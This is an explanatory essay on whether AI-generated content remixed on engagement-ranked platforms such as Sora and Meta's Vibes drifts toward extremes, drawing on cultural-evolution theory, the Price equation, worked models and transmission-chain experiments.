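# Engagement-Driven Remixing and the Drift of AI-Generated Content Toward Extremes

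## The loop of generating, ranking and remixing

Engagement-driven remixing is the repeated copying and altering of online content in places where viewers' reactions decide what spreads. People did this with jokes, songs and photographs long before AI. Now they can also use a generator, an AI model that produces text, images, audio or video on request. With one, somebody who has no editing skill can rework a stranger's picture by typing a sentence. The result is a remix, a new item that someone makes by altering or recombining an existing one, usually with a generator. It is an open question whether content becomes more violent, sexual, outrageous or bizarre as people rework it, becomes blander, or accumulates without changing in any consistent direction.

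In late November 2023, a joke spread among users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which had just gained the ability to make pictures with an image generator called DALL-E 3. Users asked for a picture, then repeatedly asked for more of one quality. The examples in The Latch's *Pushing ChatGPT’s Image Generation to the Extreme* include a bowl of ramen that gets spicier, a Switzerland that gets "more Swiss", and a "meme lord" that the editor of the website Know Your Meme kept asking ChatGPT to exaggerate. Fear, in *AI art gets even more bizarre in viral ‘make it more’ trend*, noticed that cuteness turns slightly terrifying past a certain point. Many of the series ended in outer space. According to The Latch, users often liked the third picture best, and after that the noodles and hamsters began to float among galaxies. Complex's *People Are Using AI to Generate Bizarre Images of Angry Croissants*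 (2023) opens with the same observation.

The "Make It More" trend is weak evidence that remixing escalates by itself, because the user supplied the direction at every step. BGR's *ChatGPT 'Make It More' Trend Goes Viral* describes the game as starting small and asking for more, and a generator that follows instructions will intensify whatever quality the user names. If anything, ChatGPT discouraged escalation. One Reddit user got a message that a cartoon hamster's hunger had reached the limit of sensible exaggeration, though users who insisted got their picture anyway. The series that reached the press were also the ones people found funny enough to post, and none of these articles reports how many others fizzled out.

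People asked for images that were spicier, hungrier or sillier, and the generator added galaxies unprompted. The Latch guesses that its training data links extreme versions of things to the cosmos, which is plausible but untested. The pictures became more extreme in the ways users requested, but also more alike. In a post that Fear reproduces, one user promised to have ChatGPT make a goose a little sillier for every 10 likes. Likes determined how far that series went, which is much closer to what happens on a social platform, except that the user announced the rule in advance.

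Kapwing's *How to do the 100x ChatGPT Image Trend* explains a similar game in which the user asks only for an exact replica of the last picture, up to a hundred times. Large changes still build up, although nobody asks for more of anything. Drift is a change in the average of some property, in a consistent direction, over successive steps, where a step is one act of copying or remixing. The changes in the replicas alone don't show drift, because they might have no consistent direction.

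### The loop, step by step

Hardly anyone on a social platform types "make it more", so if content escalates there, the escalation must come from the cycle of generating, ranking and remixing, which can produce it without any single person intending it.

Someone makes an item and posts it. A ranked feed, which orders items by predicted engagement, shows it to some viewers. The platform records their engagement, meaning their views, watch time, likes, replies, shares and remixes, and the ranking system uses those records to decide who sees the item next. Some viewers remix it, and their versions compete with the original for attention in the same feed. The cycle can repeat as long as people keep remixing. An original and all the remixes that descend from it are called a lineage.

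For a while these steps happened in separate places, with people generating a picture in one tool and posting it in another. In September 2025 Meta and OpenAI each combined them in one product. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI videos. Users could remix any video they saw and post the result to the feed or to Instagram and Facebook, which Meta also owns, according to *Introducing Vibes* (2025). On 30 September OpenAI launched the Sora app, which *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes as a place to create videos, remix other people's and browse a feed of them. By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026.

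Cheap generation changes each part of the cycle, and in different ways.

Generative AI reduces the money, time and skill needed to make an item. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of how Sora portrays the illness, describes AI video as far faster and cheaper than traditional editing. The prompts people typed show how little skill is needed. *From Video Clips to Creation Trajectory* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 103,400 public Sora records, filtered from about 180,000. Of the prompts that started a new video, 52.2% had ten words or fewer, and about a tenth had more than a hundred. A maker can also try many variants before posting any. The help page for Meta's Vibes tells users who dislike the pictures on offer to tap a button for more. This adds a private round of selection before the public one, and the platform's counts don't record the taste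 that guides it.

At the ranking stage, the main change is that the pool of candidates is larger, while viewers have roughly as much time as before. If a feed has a hundred slots, growing the pool from a thousand candidates to a hundred thousand means it shows the top thousandth instead of the top tenth. The ranking criteria then matter much more. OpenAI outlined Sora's criteria in *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), which lists the signals the system might use: a user's own activity, their ChatGPT history unless they switch that off, the views, likes, comments and remixes on a post, requests to see less of something, the author's follower count, and whether the post breaks the rules. From these the system predicted whether a person would like an item and want to "riff off of" it. At launch OpenAI wrote that it was not optimising for time spent in the feed and would favour videos likely to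 inspire new ones.

That choice of target matters for the direction of any drift. A shocking clip can hold viewers without giving them anything to build on, while a dull clip with an obvious slot to fill, such as a place for the user's own face, can be ideal for remixing. A feed that ranks by expected remixing may therefore show more templates and less spectacle than one that ranks by watch time. OpenAI's description isn't enough to tell which way this would move content on any particular scale.

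A remix is both a reaction and a new item, unlike a like, which only adds to a count. In an app like Sora, a much-remixed video could therefore rise in the ranking as new versions of it multiplied. The viewers and creators were also largely the same people, if the Sora team's own figures are right. *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a write-up of an interview with the team by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that nearly 100% of users created something on their first day and 70% did when they came back.

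To remix a post on Vibes, a user taps a button, describes a change to the image or motion, swaps in a different person or song, and posts the result. The original author gets a notification. YouTube (2026) added a similar free feature to its short videos, using Google's Gemini Omni model. Each remix there links back to its source, and creators can opt out. How easy remixing is depends partly on company policy, and companies can misjudge it. *Meta removes Instagram's AI remix option* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta let people use other users' public Instagram posts to make AI images, with every account opted in by default, and removed the feature two days later after a backlash.

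The Sora records give some idea of the shape of lineages when remixing is this easy. Yang and colleagues kept 18,451 original videos and 76,964 single edits, about four edits for every original. They also traced 8,024 chains of at least two edits in a row, of which 61.5% stopped at two edits and only 7.8% went beyond four. This suggests that lineages are wide and shallow, which leaves little room for the gradual escalation that people usually worry about. However, Yang and colleagues describe the edits as users refining a video through successive instructions, so a chain need not pass from one person to another. They also dropped videos that were no longer accessible, which presumably excluded any that OpenAI had taken down for breaking a rule. The labels on the edits record what changed (about half altered an object in the scene, about a quarter the style), but not whether the result was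 more violent or more strange.

Last, the remix goes back into circulation. Posts on Vibes are public, appear in the feed and can be remixed further, according to another Meta help page. The company's newer image generator lets users send a picture straight to a chat, a story or the Instagram feed, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026).

Accounts also copy videos without remixing them, but this seems to draw less engagement. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (2026), a study of AI-made football videos, compared faces across 1,548 of them to find repeated footage. It found 124 groups of reposts containing 772 videos, half the sample. Relative to the size of the account's audience, later copies drew far less engagement than the first appearance. Accounts that repost may differ from accounts that originate, so repetition may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, if viewers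 tire of copies, anyone who wants engagement has a reason to alter the video, and a generator makes that very easy.

### Three meanings of "more extreme"

People who argue about the drift toward extremes often mean different things by "extreme." Extremity can be measured only as distance along a named scale, such as violence, sexual explicitness, outrage or strangeness. The spicier ramen is extreme in this sense, and so is a bloodier fight scene.

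"Extreme" also commonly means far from the usual. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) describes opening the app and seeing a mouse breakdancing in a blue suit, a tidal wave, a waving cat and Jesus handing out fish. These clips are very odd compared with ordinary life, but most would score close to zero for violence or sexual explicitness. What counts as unusual also depends on the comparison. In a feed full of dancing mice, a plain clip of a man waiting for a bus is the outlier. A feed can therefore become stranger to a newcomer while each item in it becomes more typical of the feed.

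For regulators and safety teams, the most important meaning of "extreme" is being close to or past a rule against harm. Platforms enforce such rules through safeguards, which are the training, filters and policies that stop a generator or platform from producing or showing certain content. OpenAI's list of what it kept out of the Sora feed includes graphic sex, graphic violence, unhealthy dieting, criticism of someone's appearance, and the likeness of a living person who has not consented. A calm, realistic video of a neighbour eating lunch could break that last rule while ranking lowest on every other scale of extremeness and looking like many other videos. Rules can also change overnight, so an item can become "extreme" in this sense without being altered.

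These measures can move in opposite directions within a single lineage. A remix that replaces a cartoon character with a real classmate may be less strange than the original but break a rule the original didn't. So the claim that content "gets more extreme" means little without a stated scale.

### Three rival expectations

The most familiar argument is for drift toward extremes. Strong content draws strong reactions, the feed spreads what draws reactions, and remixers start from what has spread and make it a little stronger. If that is right, average strength on some scale should rise at each step through selection, because stronger items are shown and remixed more than others.

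The opposite prediction is that content becomes more generic. A generator may fill in whatever the prompt leaves open with the most familiar patterns from its training data, and a ten-word prompt leaves a lot open. Remixers also start from the same popular templates. Items should then grow more alike, and unusual ones rarer, as lineages converge on a few attractors, which are kinds of content that repeated copying tends toward wherever it starts. The galaxies of 2023 look like one such attractor.

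The remaining possibility is that the mix of content stays the same while the total grows, so rare kinds of item turn up more often because every kind does. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes platforms that are overwhelmed by AI content but still encourage people to make it.

The three can be true together on different scales, or in different corners of one platform, and the ramen pictures managed escalation and convergence at once. But they make different predictions about any one scale, and the most readily available evidence, a rising number of bad items, is poor at telling them apart. The number of bad items is the total number of items multiplied by the share that are bad:

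$$B = N \times p$$

Suppose a platform carries a million clips a month and one in 10,000, or 100 clips, is violent enough to break its rules. The number of violent clips would rise to 2,000 if the total grew to 20 million and the share stayed the same, or if the total stayed at a million and the share rose to one in 500. In both cases, moderators would have the same number of clips to remove, and a journalist collecting examples would have the same number to choose from. Even if content converged and the share fell to a fifth of its original level, a fiftyfold increase in the total would still produce ten times as many violent clips.

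The worst examples don't reliably show drift either, because they get worse as people make more clips. If violence scores follow a bell curve that never moves, the highest score in a sample of a thousand will lie, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest in a sample of a million about 4.9. Small drifts are also hard to detect by counting violations. If the rule prohibits scores more than three standard deviations above the mean, shifting the whole curve up by half a standard deviation multiplies the number of violations by about 4.6, and so does making 4.6 times as many clips. Real scores are unlikely to follow a neat bell curve, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on the shape.

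A rising share of extreme posts distinguishes drift from growth in volume alone. Measuring that share requires random samples of everything posted, scored on a stated scale, at two or more points in time. Scoring each remix against its own source is better, because a platform's overall mix can also shift when different people join. If only volume is growing, a developer can estimate the number of harmful items by measuring how often a generator produces them before release and multiplying by expected use. With drift, that estimate will be too low, and the error will grow with each round of remixing.

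## Theory: how copying and choosing give content a direction

Cultural evolution is the study of how songs, tools and stories change. The anthropologists, biologists and psychologists in this field were arguing about drift long before AI remixing existed, and most of their arguments concern two processes. In selection, people meet many versions of a thing and pass some on more often than others. In transformation, people alter a thing as they pass it on, and different people alter it in the same direction.

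On a platform like Sora or Vibes, the generator and the user who prompts it do much of the transforming, and the ranked feed and its viewers do the selecting. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this division when it describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture.

### How copying alone can move content

If a photocopier makes every copy slightly darker than its original, and someone keeps copying the latest copy, the page eventually turns black. After that, the machine seems to work perfectly, because a copy of a black page is also black. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, uses this example to explain how a tradition can stay the same for centuries among people who are not especially good at copying. The tradition may have already reached a form that their copying doesn't change.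 Researchers in the field call such a form, like the black page, an attractor.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *Explaining Culture* (1996) that people seldom copy one another in a strict sense. They interpret what they see or hear and produce their own version, drawing on what they already know. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. If students only copied, the mistake would spread through their notes and on to anyone who borrowed them. Instead, students usually write the word correctly, and they correct it the same way because they all know the same spelling. Shared corrections like these bring content back to one version, whereas random mistakes would scatter it in every direction.

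Claidière and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case, the English pronunciation of the Latin word "data". They assume that each "dar-ta" people hear leads to five more "dar-ta"s and four "day-ta"s, because "day-ta" fits English better, while each "day-ta" leads to five more "day-ta"s and only 0.1 "dar-ta"s. If one speaker in a thousand says "day-ta" at the start, the mix settles at 86% "day-ta" after 40 steps. Each "dar-ta" prompts more speech in total than each "day-ta" (9 new utterances against 5.1), but "dar-ta" still becomes the minority because nearly half of the utterances it prompts are "day-ta".

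Sperber called an attractor "an abstract, statistical construct" in a passage that Buskell (2017) quotes at length in *What are cultural attractors?*. On this view, calling galaxies an attractor for the "Make It More" pictures describes where the pictures went but doesn't explain why. Buskell sorts the possible causes into three groups. The first is how people reconstruct what they learn, through memory, perception and background knowledge. The second is people's motives, as when the Qing dynasty made the Manchu haircut compulsory on pain of death. The third is their surroundings, such as whether there is clay to make pots. All three probably have counterparts on a remixing platform, in the generator's training, in whatever rewards creators get, and in which edits the remix button makes easy.

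Attraction doesn't require sloppy copying, which is the part of the theory most relevant to generators. Morin points out that many errors in medieval manuscripts began as corrections, when monks restored what they took to be the proper word. The same skill could repair a faulty text or damage a correct one. A generator that reliably turns a smudged hand into a normal one may, for the same reason, turn a deliberately odd face into a normal one. It would still score well on a copying test that used only ordinary pictures.

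### What repeated learning converges on

Psychologists have a more mathematical version of the same idea, called iterated learning. One learner sees some examples, guesses the rule behind them, and produces new examples. The next learner sees only those new examples and does the same. In 2007, Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out where such a chain ends up if the learners are Bayesian, meaning that they start with a prior probability for each possible rule and update it on the evidence. Far enough down the chain, the probability that a learner holds a given rule equals that rule's prior probability, regardless of the examples that started the chain.

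For example, suppose learners expect clips of a certain kind to score about 3 for intensity, with a variance of 0.8, and that any single clip is noisy evidence, with a variance of 0.2. By Bayes' rule, each learner's best guess is then 80% what they saw and 20% what they expected. If the first clip scores 10 and each learner's copy is passed to the next, the average score is 8.6 after one step, 5.3 after five and 3.75 after ten. Each learner gives the clip more weight than their expectation, but they all share the same expectation, so each step removes a fifth of the remaining difference from it.

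This result depends on Griffiths and Kalish's assumptions that all learners share one prior, learn only from the previous person in the chain, and pick a rule at random in proportion to how probable it seems after seeing that person's examples. If learners always pick the most probable rule instead, they can exaggerate their shared expectations. They may never reach those expectations if they also get fresh examples from outside the chain. The model also leaves out people choosing which examples to pass on, which is most of what happens on a social platform.

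It is also debatable whether a generator has expectations in this sense. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) avoids the assumption by defining an attractor as the value at which repeated processing would stop changing a text, and it measures such values in several language models. This definition is enough for forecasting drift, which requires only that the pull be steady.

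### The case for selection

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson built much of the rival tradition, borrowing their mathematics from population genetics. In their models people copy fairly faithfully, and culture changes mainly because people copy some things, or some people, more than others. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) give baby names as an example in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* Parents mostly choose from existing names, and their choices make some names more common and others less so.

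*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) describes a more striking case, taken from a historical study of violin sound holes. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, the holes changed from circles to the familiar f-shape, which helps the instrument project sound much better. The changes were small enough to be accidents of workmanship, and makers copied the violins that happened to sound better. In the early nineteenth century, two makers, Savart and Chanot, tried to design better violins from scientific principles, but their designs sounded worse and died out.

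Everyone in the dispute accepts that both processes occur, but they disagree about which one determines the outcome. Henrich and Boyd (2002) modeled this question, and Acerbi and Mesoudi retell their model with beliefs about the moon. At one extreme people think of the moon as a being with intentions, at the other as a big rock. Mixed beliefs are possible but less coherent, so anyone who learns one shifts toward the nearer extreme. If people are slightly more likely to learn from those who hold the rock view, everyone ends up holding that view, even if the pull toward the other extreme is far stronger, as long as at least one person starts close enough to the rock view to be drawn to it. Strong attraction sorts everybody into one of two camps, and then a small difference in how often people copy each camp decides the result.

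Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that Henrich and Boyd's conclusion follows from how their model treats attraction. In the model, a belief within an attractor's range always moves to it, whereas Sperber's original idea was that the belief probably moves toward the attractor but sometimes moves away. The model also assumes that the belief people prefer to copy is one of the attractors, which need not be true.

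Their counterexample concerns cigarettes. People can smoke from 0 to 30 a day. In each step, newcomers prefer to learn from people who smoke ten, then adjust the number they learned, with the strongest pull around five and 25. Buskell explains that without the preference, smokers cluster at five and 25. With both forces, the clusters sit near those values but not on them, and the distribution leans toward ten. If the preference is strong enough, almost everyone ends up around ten, although nobody would stay there through adjustment alone. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this reply more convincing, but note that modellers on either side can get the result they want by choosing assumptions, so only evidence about particular kinds of content can settle the question.

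Buskell uses the same model to separate four things that writers call an attractor: a pattern in how people alter what they copy, a point around which items cluster, a type that is becoming more common, and a distribution at which everything settles. These tend to coincide without selection but can differ when there is selection, as the smokers at ten show. The pattern of alteration is the most useful of the four for thinking about generators because a developer can measure it without an audience, whereas the distribution at which everything settles also depends on the audience.

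Claidière and colleagues later broadened "attraction" to include selection as a special case. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that the word would then mean any directional change, which the field already calls cultural evolution, and they would keep it for transformation. Their narrower use seems right for practical purposes, if only because a company that finds violent remixes multiplying would fix a generator that makes remixes more violent differently from a feed that promotes the violent ones.

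### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later took up evolutionary theory in London, found a way to separate the two processes exactly. Take a set of items and all the remixes that people make from them. Let *z* be an item's position on some stated scale, such as violence, and let *w* be the number of remixes it gets. The Price equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

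The left side is the change in the average from the source items to their remixes. A bar marks an average. Dividing by the average number of remixes keeps the total number from affecting the result.

The first term on the right is selection. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between how many remixes an item gets and how violent it is. It is positive if more violent items get more remixes, negative if they get fewer, and zero if violence makes no difference.

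The second term is transformation. Δ*z* is the average difference between an item and its remixes, and *E* is the average over all source items. Multiplying by *w* gives more weight to items that people remix often, because their changes show up in more of the new content.

Suppose three clips score 1, 2 and 3 for violence and get zero, one and two remixes respectively. The clips average 2. If the remixes were exact copies, they would score 2, 3 and 3, an average of 2.67, so selection contributes +0.67. If the generator instead makes each remix half a point less violent than its source, transformation contributes −0.5. The remixes then average 2.17, so average violence rises even though the generator reduces it in every remix.

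Price's equation holds whatever the numbers are, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Some critics call it empty for this reason, and compare it to the footballer's line that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison and replies that somebody learning the game needs to know this. The equation gives a precise meaning to the question of how much of a past change was due to selection, but it doesn't predict the next step, when people may choose differently.

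*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows that choosing and copying can produce the same trend. It simulated 1,000 singers over 20 steps, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In the first version, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they picked teachers at random but simplified what they heard, forgetting some details and filling in something obvious. In the third, they sought out singers with complicated songs but forgot even more. The average song became simpler along almost identical curves in all three versions, even though learners in the third preferred complicated songs.

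The same would hold for a platform. If the average clip became more violent over a year, or stayed the same, that alone wouldn't show whether viewers were choosing violence. This is less of a problem in genetics because DNA copying is nearly unbiased, so biologists can usually treat the second term as zero.

Mesoudi looked for patterns that might distinguish selection from transformation. In his simulations, selection produces an S-shaped rise, slow at first and then fast, while transformation produces a steady one. But he notes that other researchers had already shown that transformation can also produce an S-shape if people differ in how strongly they transform. Population size looks more promising, because larger populations speed up selection by providing more variety to choose from but don't change the speed of transformation.

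The direct method is to score every source and every remix and count the remixes. Platforms that link each remix to its source already have most of the data this requires. Mesoudi cautions that the second term can include effects other than transformation when selection is strong or the surroundings change. For instance, if a war broke out between two measurements, remixes of all kinds might become more violent for reasons largely unrelated to the generator.

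### A worked example

The Price equation yields a forecast once we assume how people choose clips and how the generator alters them. Suppose the intensities of the clips on a platform follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. People pick a clip of intensity *z* to remix with a weight of $e^{bz}$, where *b* measures their taste for intensity. If *b* is 0.5, a clip one unit stronger than another is about 1.65 times as likely to get picked. The generator then moves each remix a fraction *k* of the way toward its own usual intensity, *a*, and adds enough random variation to keep the variance at 1. Unlike in economic models of competition for engagement, nobody in this example makes content with an audience in mind.

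Weighting a bell curve of variance 1 in this way slides the whole curve up by *b*. So if the average clip has intensity *m*, the average clip that people pick has intensity *m* + *b*, and the average remix has

$$m' = (1-k)(m+b) + ka$$

Let the generator's usual intensity be 3, let *b* be 0.5 and *k* be 0.2, and start the platform at 3. People pick clips that average 3.5, and the generator pulls those a fifth of the way back, to 3.4. In the Price equation's terms, selection added 0.5 and transformation took away 0.1. The next steps give 3.72 and 3.98. The climb slows because the pull grows with the distance from 3, and it stops when the pull exactly cancels the choice. That happens at

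$$m^* = a + \frac{(1-k)\,b}{k}$$

which is 5 with these numbers. Other settings give quite different endings:

| Taste for intensity (*b*) | Pull of the generator (*k*) | Average settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

In this model, people's choices set the direction of drift, because the sign of *b* determines whether content moves above or below the generator's usual intensity. With the same generator, an audience that prefers gentler clips lowers the average to 1, and an audience with no preference leaves it at 3. A platform's content can therefore become intense even if its generator is mild when nobody is choosing.

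It is less obvious that faithful copying makes things worse. Halving the generator's pull doubles the distance that content can drift, and a bit more. A generator that imposes its own habits on everything annoys people who want to change one detail of a picture and keep the rest, so developers have every reason to make it more faithful. But those habits also drag extreme content back toward the ordinary. If the generator copied perfectly, with *k* at zero, the average would rise by 0.5 at every step and never settle. (A generator with extreme habits is another matter, since there the pull itself would be the problem.)

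Drift can also stop while the pressure behind it continues. When the average is 5, people still pick clips half a unit stronger than average, but the generator pulls them back by half a unit. A flat average therefore doesn't show that the audience has lost interest in more intense clips. If the company released a more faithful generator, with *k* at 0.1, the average would start climbing toward 7.5 without any change in people's taste.

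Lineages may be too short to reach these settling points. Starting from 3, the average after four steps is 4.18 with the stronger pull and 4.55 with the weaker one, a small gap compared with the one between their settling points. Only a small minority of the edit chains that researchers traced on Sora went beyond four edits. If remixing generally looks like that, most lineages end well before the average settles, and the settling points in the table are a better guide to the direction of drift than to the levels a platform would reach soon.

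The assumption about taste is the most likely to be wrong. A constant *b* means that people always want a little more, however extreme things already are. The "Make It More" players often liked the third picture best, which suggests that preference peaks. Suppose people like clips best at 5 and lose interest on either side, along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the generator still tends toward 3 and *k* is 0.2, the average settles at about 3.9, between what the generator tends to make and what the audience likes, as in Claidière and Sperber's smoking result.

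Escalation also depends on how much the clips vary, so a generator that makes bland, similar clips partly limits it. Gardner writes the selection term as the slope of success against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. This means people with little to choose between can't move the average much, however strong their tastes. If the generator made clips so alike that the variance stayed at a half, the average in the first example would settle at 4 instead of 5.

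### What numbers alone do

Without the choosing and the pull, the bell curve never moves, but the most intense clip still gets more intense as people make more clips. On average, it lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with ten clips, 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand.

Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, but this depends on the bell curve's thin tails. If intensities followed an exponential distribution, in which very high scores are less rare, every tenfold increase would add about 2.3 standard deviations.

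New records also keep appearing when the distribution of clips stays the same. In a series of independent draws from any smooth distribution, the *n*th draw has a 1 in *n* chance of being the highest so far. On average, that gives about 7 records in the first thousand clips and about 14 in the first million. Repeated news stories about a platform's most violent clip yet could therefore reflect only growth in the number of clips.

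A larger pool can also make the typical clip people see more intense, even if the typical clip people make stays the same. If a feed with a hundred slots ranked purely by intensity, its average clip would be 1.75 standard deviations above the pool's mean with a thousand clips to choose from, and 3.4 with a hundred thousand. Real feeds rank by predicted engagement, which is at best loosely related to intensity. If the correlation were 0.3, the figures would be about 0.5 and 1.0.

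If people remix what the feed shows them, the number of clips starts to affect the average. In Mesoudi's model, some learners copy the single highest-scoring item in the population, which is why larger populations move faster. Under a similar rule in the worked example, if everybody remixes the strongest of ten clips they have just seen, the clips they pick average 1.5 units above the rest instead of 0.5, and the platform settles at about 9. With the strongest of a hundred, it settles at about 13. These figures aren't predictions, since real people don't all choose the strongest clip on offer, but a larger pool can clearly turn a one-time effect into drift.

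Selection can also happen in private, as when a user generates ten versions of a remix and posts only the most intense. In the worked example, versions of a single remix vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the posted one averages about 0.9 above what the generator typically produces. That is nearly twice what public choice adds at each step. The platform's records contain the source and the posted remix but not the nine discarded versions, so anyone applying the Price equation to those records would count the increase as transformation and might blame the generator. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe the same ambiguity in a learner who picks up two of a teacher's three ideas, which is selection if we count ideas and transformation if we count people. Both descriptions are correct, but neither is much help to a developer who can't see the discarded versions.

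## Experiments in which people pass content on

On a platform, choosing and altering content happen together, but a researcher can remove one of them in a laboratory. The usual way to remove choosing is the transmission chain, which works like the children's game of telephone. The first person gets an original, often a short story, and reproduces it. The second person sees only that reproduction and makes another for the third, and so on. Every version has exactly one successor, so none can spread more than another. In the Price equation's terms, *w* is the same for every item, so selection between items is zero and only transformation remains.

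*Remembering* (1932), by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, established the method of studying how content changes as people reproduce it. In his best-known study, British readers reproduced a Native American story about a war party of ghosts, and the story gradually changed to fit their expectations. Canoes became boats, and the ghosts tended to drop out. The oldest finding in this literature is therefore that content became less strange as people reproduced it.

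### Two ways for a story to get worse

Later researchers put frightening or unpleasant material into the chains, and many report that stories grow more negative as people retell them. This can happen for two different reasons.

Suppose a message starts with ten reassuring and ten alarming statements, and people forget the reassuring ones faster. After a few retellings, two reassuring and five alarming statements are left. The message is now 71% alarming instead of 50%, although nobody invented anything and it contains half as many alarming statements as before. This is selection among the details inside a story. Alternatively, retellers may turn an ambiguous detail into a threat or add a warning of their own. This second process matters more for escalation because only it can make a story contain something worse than the original did.

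Later studies of risk build on an experiment that mostly shows the first process. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of seven to twelve people and analysed at most ten from each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. Everybody got €15. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to curves fitted to the data, 11% of the reassuring statements and 24% of the alarming ones would remain by the tenth person, which would make an evenly balanced message about 69% alarming.

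The chains' subject matter diverged even as their tone moved in the same direction. At the first position, about half the information in one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth position 87% was. One chain ended on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

That direction may reflect the participants more than alarming content in general. They were already worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, and the more worried ones tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was only 0.25. Some people instead made the message calmer. Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains in which each speaker nudges the message toward their own view. A worried group made a neutral message alarming, and a calm group made it reassuring. After 50 retellings, nearly every message was strongly one or the other. The model assumes that speakers nudge messages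 this way, so the simulation shows what would happen over a long chain if they did, which the experiment's ten-person chains can't show.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) compared nuclear energy, a topic people dread, with food additives, a milder one. Their 154 participants wrote messages online in 14 chains of eight positions. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Negative statements made up 74% of statements in the nuclear messages and 65% in the food messages.

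The share rose significantly along the chains about nuclear energy but not along those about food, and Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread speeds up the shift toward negative content. In their own test of that difference, however, the effect of position in the chain did not vary significantly with the topic. With seven chains on each topic, a moderate rise in the food chains could easily go undetected. The data do support the claim that people passed on a more negative mix than the articles contained, and more so for nuclear energy.

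They also tried a correction. At the sixth position each chain split in two, and in one branch the sixth person read the original articles as well as the latest message. This cut the rate of distortion from 61% to 20%, but the messages were not significantly less negative. People got the facts right and still chose the bad ones. (Again this compares seven messages with seven on each topic, so a modest benefit isn't ruled out.)

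In this experiment, when the message a person received was ten percentage points more negative, the message they wrote was about 5.7 points more negative, after controlling for prior knowledge and initial worry. A carry-over below one, here about 0.57, means that differences shrink at each step, as they do with the Bayesian learners, so the chain settles at some level instead of escalating without limit. Noise in the scoring would make the carry-over look smaller than it is, but nothing here suggests that it exceeds one.

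### When the story itself changes

In *The sky is falling* (2017), Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two processes. Ninety-two chains of four people passed along a story containing clearly positive, clearly negative, and ambiguous events. The negative events survived better than the positive ones, which is the first process. The ambiguous events also became more negative with each retelling, which is the second. Bebbington and colleagues expected anxious people to do this more, but showing participants videos meant to raise or lower their anxiety made no difference.

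The story was fiction, which may matter. In *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the paper at Cognition and Culture, Piers Kelly points out that trouble makes for a good plot, whereas listeners don't mind a dull true story. Much of what people post on video apps is closer to fiction than to news.

True news also changes as people pass it on. Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim ran a series of experiments in which people summarised news for one another. According to Penn Today, the experiments drew on data from 11,000 participants. *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (Grigorian and Ngoh, 2022) explains that the summaries lost facts and gained opinions, mostly negative ones, even when the original story contained nothing negative. Forgetting can't explain the added opinions, so this is strong evidence for the second process. The effect was greatest when retellers thought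 they knew more than their audience and wanted to guide them. Letting people read the original reduced the effect but didn't remove it, which is relevant to platforms that link each remix to its source.

Retellers emphasised the good news about a product when it was more surprising than the bad news. People seem to pick whatever they expect to hold attention, which is often bad news. If so, people who see a feed full of disasters would eventually start passing on stories of kind gestures instead, but nobody in these experiments saw enough of any one type of content for that to happen.

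Not every study finds a negative slant. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2017) had 120 people pass on urban legends in chains of three. Participants recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than unemotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Amusement and surprise helped a legend survive, as did disgust. If that is right, recall depends on how intense the emotion is, and a chain can preserve strongly emotional content without making it grimmer.

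### Hearing, remembering and passing on

Transmission chain experiments mainly test memory, but a story also needs people who are willing to hear it and repeat it. In *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats* (2014), Eriksson and Coultas treated these as three separate phases: choose-to-receive, encode-and-retrieve and choose-to-transmit. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that they found disgusting content in urban legends had an advantage in all three phases, and it compares the first and last phases to sharing on social media.

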